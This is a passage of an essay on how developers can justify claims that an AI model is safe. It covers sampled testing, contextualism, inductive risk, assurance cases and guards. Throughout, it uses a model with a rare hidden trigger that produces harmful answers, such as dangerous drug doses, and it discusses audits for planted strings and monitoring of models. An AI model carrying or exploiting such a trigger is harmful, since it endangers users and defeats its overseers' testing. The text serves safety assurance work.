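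*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that the verdicts do not converge as the sample grows if the severity cutoff is fixed, at 0.95 for example, but do converge if the cutoff rises towards 1 at a suitable rate. A developer who moves from 10,000 prompts to a million should therefore require a severity above 0.95.

### Combining the conditions

Some philosophers think that sensitivity and modal safety belong in one account, and that severe testing is a highly developed form of sensitivity. To establish a claim, an inquirer must rule out the ways it could easily have been false. Ruling one out requires sensitivity, meaning that the evidence would have been different if the claim had been false in that way. Modal safety determines which errors are close enough to need ruling out, although the standard may also vary with context.

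In the example, a new model could easily have had a harm rate of one in 1,000, and the sample would have shown it. AISI's record suggests that the model could also easily have had a trigger as rare as one in a billion, which the sample would not have shown. The developer can therefore claim a low harm rate but not the absence of triggers. The developer can ignore the remote possibility that somebody secretly replaced all 10,000 answers with harmless ones, unless there is reason to suspect it.

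The proposal does not settle how to rank possible errors by closeness, and philosophers who accept it can still disagree about particular cases. Sensitivity and modal safety also depend on facts the developer may be unable to check, such as how easily training could have gone differently. A developer who has to defend a release to a regulator needs reasons they can state. Detection chances help to provide such reasons because anyone who knows how the developer ran the test can calculate them.

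The combined account also helps explain why different kinds of evidence are worth collecting even when they hardly change the probability. After the clean result, the probability that the next answer would be harmless was already 0.99999. Neither an audit of the training data for planted strings nor another 10,000 random prompts could raise that figure much. But a good audit might well find a planted string, while the extra prompts would have almost no chance of revealing it.

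## Which possible failures must be ruled out

Nobody can rule out every way a model might fail, so anyone who claims to know that a model is safe has left some possible failures unexamined. On the modal safety view, they may ignore an error that could not easily have happened. On other accounts, which failures they may ignore depends on who is making the claim, how bad a mistake would be, or which doubts reviewers have raised.

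### A standard that depends on the speaker

In *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, a memorandum for NASA, Chen (2025) describes a car buyer called John. He reads expert reviews, takes test drives, looks up crash-test statistics and buys a car that people consider reliable. He says he knows it is safe, and his friends agree. Jeanine, an engineer who designed an important part of the car's safety system, says John doesn't know this, because he doesn't understand how the system works. She adds that she doesn't know it either, because she doesn't fully understand how her part fits in with the rest.

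John and Jeanine both sound reasonable, but they seem to contradict each other. Chen resolves this with *contextualism*, the view that the meaning of "John knows the car is safe" depends partly on the situation of the person saying it. Many ordinary words work this way. Someone tidying a house can truly say that all the mugs are in the dishwasher, although the neighbours have mugs too. A highway can be flat by the standards for roads but bumpy by those for laboratory glass. The philosopher Peter Unger argued from such comparisons that hardly anything is flat. David Lewis replied that Unger had merely switched to an unusual standard and the highway was still flat by the usual one.

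The standard for knowledge varies in its set of *relevant alternatives*, the possibilities a person must rule out to count as knowing something. For John, these include the possibility that the car did badly in crash tests, which his research rules out. Jeanine's job is to think about much less likely malfunctions, so her set is larger, and she applies it to John as well as to herself. Both can therefore be speaking truly. Chen doesn't define a higher standard as greater certainty, because someone who is only "pretty sure" of something already seems not to know it.

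In the example, a vet who has used the service for a year without trouble might say "I know the next answer will be harmless", while the developer's safety engineer denies that the vet knows this, because of rare inputs. Contextualism allows both statements to be true. But nobody can know the no-harm claim by any standard, because it is false. Chen writes about knowledge, but one could treat the word "justified" in the same way.

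Chen considers a rival view, defended by John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, that whether someone knows something depends on that person's situation, not the speaker's. John says that Jeanine knows the car is safe, and Jeanine says that she doesn't. If her situation settles the matter, one of them is wrong. If Jeanine is wrong, John is a better judge of her position than she is. If John is wrong, he knows the car is safe by his own lower standard, while Jeanine, an engineer who helped design it, does not. Chen rejects both results. The second would also mean that users could know an AI service was safe when its developers did not.

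Chen argues that John and Jeanine can both be right and still disagree about which standard is better. Jeanine can say that lives are at stake, and John can reply that beyond some point, the reduction in risk isn't worth what it takes to be more certain. Safety regulations settle much of this in advance, because regulators and manufacturers agree on which failures a manufacturer has to rule out. A buyer who knows that a car meets the regulations can then rule out failures they could never have investigated themselves. But buyers may assume the regulations cover more than they do.

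Engineering standards for cars and aircraft set how much safety work each level of risk requires. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* pointed out in 2025 that developers of the most advanced AI models had no such standard and had to decide for themselves how much safety work was enough.

### Whether anyone may still ignore the trigger

Suppose the vet hears that someone has found a trigger, but that nobody at the company knows what it is. Lewis held that people have to rule out any possibility they are paying attention to, because they are no longer ignoring it. The vet can't rule out that the next question will be the trigger, so the vet can no longer truly say "I know the next answer will be harmless". What the vet said last week may still have been true, because nobody was considering the possibility then.

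The usual objection is that mentioning any doubt would then destroy knowledge. A competitor who invented a story about a trigger would undermine the developer's knowledge as much as a tester who found a real one. If somebody asked whether a hacker had replaced all 10,000 logged answers, the developer would no longer know even the test results. A company could also protect its knowledge by forbidding staff to talk about possible failures. Lewis accepted that raising such doubts destroys knowledge, but thought the loss was only temporary.

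A more moderate contextualist can say that mentioning a doubt only proposes a higher standard, which others may decline. Chen cites Jonathan Ichikawa's view that people in a conversation feel pressure to settle on one standard and in effect choose it together. The vet could reasonably refuse to consider a rumour nobody has evidence for.

A possible failure is harder to dismiss when a tester has demonstrated its trigger. Someone sends the trigger about every ten days, and the vet knows nothing that distinguishes the next query from the others. Lewis used this kind of resemblance to explain why the holder of a lottery ticket can't ignore the possibility of winning. So people who learn of a real trigger usually have to take it into account when they ask about the next answer, though they can dismiss an invented one.

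Developers may still be able to rule out a failure after learning that a rare input triggers it. A developer who has the exact string can block it, and one who knows only the kind of question can make the model refuse all questions of that kind. A developer who knows only that a trigger exists can do neither. Learning of a rare trigger does not affect the claim that the harm rate is below one in 1,000.

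### What a mistake would cost

Which possibilities people bother to rule out also depends on the consequences of being wrong. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid considering these consequences. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In an example close to AI testing, Rudner said that someone who infers from a sample that a batch of belt buckles has no defects needs less evidence than someone who concludes that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

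Kaur derives a rule for how much evidence a given cost requires. A developer is deciding whether to release a model that is either unsafe or acceptable. Releasing an unsafe model has one cost, and needlessly delaying an acceptable one has another. The developer should release the model if the expected cost of doing so is no higher than the expected cost of delay:

P(unsafe) × cost of a wrong release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay

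Call the first cost divided by the second the *cost ratio*. Rearranging gives a limit on the odds that the model is unsafe:

P(unsafe) ÷ P(acceptable) ≤ 1 ÷ cost ratio

The odds after testing are the odds before testing multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, so the developer needs:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (cost ratio × prior odds)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result for an unsafe model divided by its probability for an acceptable one, so a smaller ratio is stronger evidence of safety. Suppose an unsafe service would do $10 million of damage a day and a delay would cost $100,000 a day, a cost ratio of 100. If the developer starts with even odds, the likelihood ratio has to be 1/100 or less, meaning the test result is at least 100 times more probable for an acceptable model than for an unsafe one.

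In Kaur's version of this case, the unsafe model causes harm once in 10,000 answers and the acceptable model once in 20,000. A test that finds no harm is then strong enough evidence only if it covers at least 92,097 answers, about nine times as many as the developer has.

Higher stakes increase the required testing less than rarer harms do. Raising the cost ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of harmless answers needed from about 92,000 to about 138,000, while making the harm ten times rarer increases it from about 92,000 to about 921,000. For an unsafe rate of one in a billion, the developer would need about 9.2 billion harmless answers, which is three months of the service's entire traffic.

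The number of harmless answers required also depends on which model counts as acceptable. Kaur's two models are hard to tell apart because their harm rates are so similar. If the acceptable model causes harm only once in a billion answers, about 46,000 harmless answers are enough. In the calculation with three harm rates, the developer began with a probability of 0.25 for one in 10,000 and 0.75 for the two lower rates together. At a cost ratio of 100, these odds of one to three require about 35,000 harmless answers. Finding the trigger rules out a rate of zero. If the discovery was equally likely at either remaining rate, it also makes the odds even, which raises the requirement by about 11,000, to 46,000. The 10,000 harmless answers from the original test still count toward the total.

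Under this rule, a developer who starts out confident enough that its model is safe doesn't have to test at all. With a cost ratio of 100 and prior odds of one in 200 that the model is unsafe, the expected cost of release is already lower than that of delay. A developer who counts only its own losses will also choose too low a cost ratio, because delay costs it money while users suffer most of the harm. Kaur therefore wants developers to publish the cost ratio and prior odds behind each clean result, which would let a regulator substitute different figures. The regulator would also need the test counts, which are often missing. In nine public disclosures about advanced models, Kaur found only one measure of harm reported with the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials.

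### Whether the cost changes the belief or only the decision

Kaur's rule is about when to release a model. *Pragmatic encroachment* is the further thesis that the consequences of a mistake affect what a person knows or is justified in believing. Hawthorne and Stanley defend it for knowledge. Their opponents hold that justification depends only on the evidence, and that the consequences affect only what someone should do.

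The two views can lead to different conclusions from the same test. Suppose the developer in the example has found the trigger and collected 40,000 harmless answers. The probability of the lower harm rate is then 0.98. With a cost ratio of 100, releasing the model requires a probability of 100/101, or about 0.99. If the threshold for belief is fixed at 0.95, the developer is justified in believing that the rate is the lower one but should not release the model yet. If the threshold rises with the cost ratio, the developer isn't justified in believing it either.

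Pragmatic encroachment is attractive mainly because it links belief to action. A developer would sound odd saying "We know the harm rate is acceptable, but we can't release the model until we find out whether it is." People also criticise reckless decisions by saying "You didn't know it was safe", and they seem to mean that the evidence was too weak for such an important decision.

The main argument against this view is that someone could gain or lose justification without learning anything about the model. If the developer bought insurance, a wrong release would cost it less, and it might become justified in believing that the harm rate is low. Defenders can reply that the harm to users counts too, and insurance doesn't prevent it. But suppose the developer's customers hire vets to check every answer before anyone acts on it. Harmful answers would then do much less damage, although the evidence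 about how often the model gives them would not change. It is more plausible that the vets make the model safer to use than that they improve the developer's grounds for a belief about its answers.

If the consequences of error affect only decisions, the developer could report a probability and let each customer weigh the harm of wrongly accepting the model against the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Richard Jeffrey gave Rudner a similar answer in 1956, arguing that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept them. Rudner had already argued that stating a probability means accepting a claim about what the probability is.

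Rudner's point applies to the people who review a model's answers, because they have to decide whether a borderline answer counts as harmful before anyone can calculate a probability. Heather Douglas described the same problem among pathologists who had to classify ambiguous liver tumours in rats exposed to dioxin. A pathologist who worries most about missing a danger will call more tumours malignant. A developer who reports that 10,000 answers were harmless has therefore already relied on judgments about which mistakes are worse, and should publish the instructions that the reviewers followed.

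### Arguments that reviewers can attack

Engineers in some industries write a safety case and invite others to find flaws in it, rather than leaving each person to decide which possibilities matter. They begin with a main claim, for instance that a service poses no unacceptable risk, then divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a strict way of writing assurance cases that separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". In the example, the measurement is that 10,000 random prompts produced no harmful answer. A useful claim would be that the harm rate is below some limit, or that the model has no trigger. The developer has to justify in writing the step from the measurement to the useful claim. A reviewer of the justification for "no trigger" could object, even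 before anyone found a trigger, that the sample would almost certainly miss such a rare input.

Their standard is that the case should be *indefeasible*. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes the idea from theories of knowledge and introduces it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and seems justified, yet she doesn't know the time. Some philosophers say this is because she is unaware that the clock has stopped, and learning this would defeat her justification. They hold that knowledge requires there to be no such defeater, unless something else defeats it in turn.

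Nobody can be certain that no defeater exists, so Rushby calls a case indefeasible if the people responsible for it can't imagine any new information that would make them withdraw it. Under the standard in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), the team must defeat every known defeater or accept it as a remaining doubt that poses negligible risk, and no credible new information should change the assessment.

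Rushby considers the worry that reviewers could raise imaginary objections forever. He answers that a finished case already contains replies to the credible objections, so the team can quickly dismiss a new one that is only a variation on them. This also answers the competitor with an invented trigger better than the contextualist does, because the team examines the objection instead of agreeing to ignore it.

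### How a safety case changes when someone finds a trigger

Suppose the developer's safety case claimed that the service posed no unacceptable risk because no input made the model cause harm, and cited the 10,000 harmless answers as evidence. If someone then reports a trigger, Bloomfield and Rushby's method would require the developer to take these steps.

1. Record the report as a doubt about the claim that no input causes harm. The case stops counting as sound at once, before anyone has checked the report.
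2. Investigate the report. If sending the string again produces the harm, the defeater is confirmed. If an outside tester refuses to reveal the string, the developer may be unable to confirm or refute the report, and the claim stays in doubt.
3. Trace the consequences. The claim that no input causes harm is false. The main claim, that the risk is acceptable, becomes unsupported, but it may still be true for some other reason. The test results themselves stand.
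4. Repair the argument, the service or both. The developer could block the string with a filter, claim only that the harm rate is below 3 in 10,000, and argue that this much harm is acceptable. The developer would also need evidence that the filter works and does no harm of its own.
5. Assess the doubt that remains, which is that the model may have other triggers.
6. Keep a record of the trigger and the response, so that later reviewers don't have to raise the same objection again.

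The fifth step is the hardest. Bloomfield and Rushby let a doubt remain only if the chance of being wrong about it, combined with the worst possible consequences, is below a threshold for concern. They add that small risks can accumulate, so ten might be tolerable even if a hundred are not. Suppose each undiscovered trigger would cost $1,000 a day, and the threshold is $20,000 a day. The developer must then show that the model has no more than 20 undiscovered triggers. The clean result can't show this, because it is compatible with about 300,000 triggers as rare as the known one. The developer needs either other evidence, such as a thorough search or an audit of the training data, or a way to limit the damage.

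A new kind of evidence can strengthen a case more than some earlier calculations implied. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reached its very high targets for each part of an argument with two methods that Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed, multiplying the confidence in each part and adding up the doubts. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these methods for general use, because the calculated confidence keeps falling as the argument gets longer, even when some parts independently support the same claim. For example, if an audit of the training data and a scan of the model would each find a planted string 90 percent of the time, and their failures were independent, at least one would find it 99 percent of the time, but multiplying the two figures would give 81 percent.

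### Why testing alone is not enough

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that no practical amount of testing is enough for critical systems, though the press and the public often blame major failures on too little testing. Airliners are allowed at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. That is about 115,000 years, and even 1,000 aircraft flying without a break would need more than a century to reach it. Aviation engineers therefore rely mainly on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, and use tests and flight experience to support that understanding.

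The AI service in the example doesn't have the problem with time, because it handles a billion queries in ten days. But the people sending those queries would be the test subjects, and someone would have to judge every answer. The developer also can't do what aviation engineers do, because nobody understands a large model well enough, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present. They recommend surrounding the model with simpler systems, or *guards*, that engineers can check thoroughly.

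If the trigger makes the model recommend a dangerous dose of a veterinary drug, an ordinary program could compare each dose in an answer with a published maximum and block any that is higher. This check would work whatever string had produced the dose, so the developer wouldn't need to find every trigger of this kind. Other harmful answers contain no number to check, and guarding against them would probably require another AI model. The two models might then fail together. Chen gives the example of an aircraft with three computers that back each other up but run the same operating system, so one bug can disable all three. Using different software in each computer makes this less likely, but each could then fail in new ways when interacting with the rest of the aircraft.

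A service does not always have to stop when a fault is found. Aviation authorities investigate every incident and order repairs, but they ground a fleet only in extreme cases, as with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. The developer of an AI service could use this argument for a trigger that does minor damage. The argument is much weaker if the trigger kills people, or if the repair could introduce faults that are more common than those it removes.

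### Safety cases that expect new hazards

A traditional safety case lists the possible hazards before the system goes into use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, think this is infeasible for AI, because developers discover many of a model's abilities and risks only by testing it under realistic conditions. They reviewed 112 studies and propose a pattern for cases in which hazards keep turning up. The main claim is limited from the start, for example to certain tasks, in a certain setting, with certain controls in place. Three arguments support it:

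- The controls work, such as limits on who can use the system and how often.
- For each hazard found so far, the developer has explained the cause and dealt with it.
- Tests after each repair show how much risk remains and whether it is falling.

When someone finds a trigger, the developer adds its cause and fix to the second argument and new test results to the third. This works well for a trigger like the copying error, where an audit of the training data can check the explanation, but badly for triggers that nobody can explain. Lee and colleagues also warn that such explanations depend on expert judgment and are prone to confirmation bias, so a developer may settle on a plausible cause too early.

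The pattern assumes that new information will keep arriving. If the main claim allows for further discoveries, this is compatible with Bloomfield and Rushby's requirement that no credible new information should change the assessment. A claim that the model has no triggers does not allow for them, because finding a single trigger refutes it. The main claim could instead be that the model's harm rate is below 3 in 10,000 and that the developer blocks each reported trigger within a day. This can still hold after many triggers are found, unless one is common or the developer fails to block one in time.

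In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the most advanced models. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability adds complexity, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models in isolated computing environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely while staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, a safety case that relied on such safeguards would be unfinished while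 a known defeater was unresolved, even if the model had passed every sampled test.
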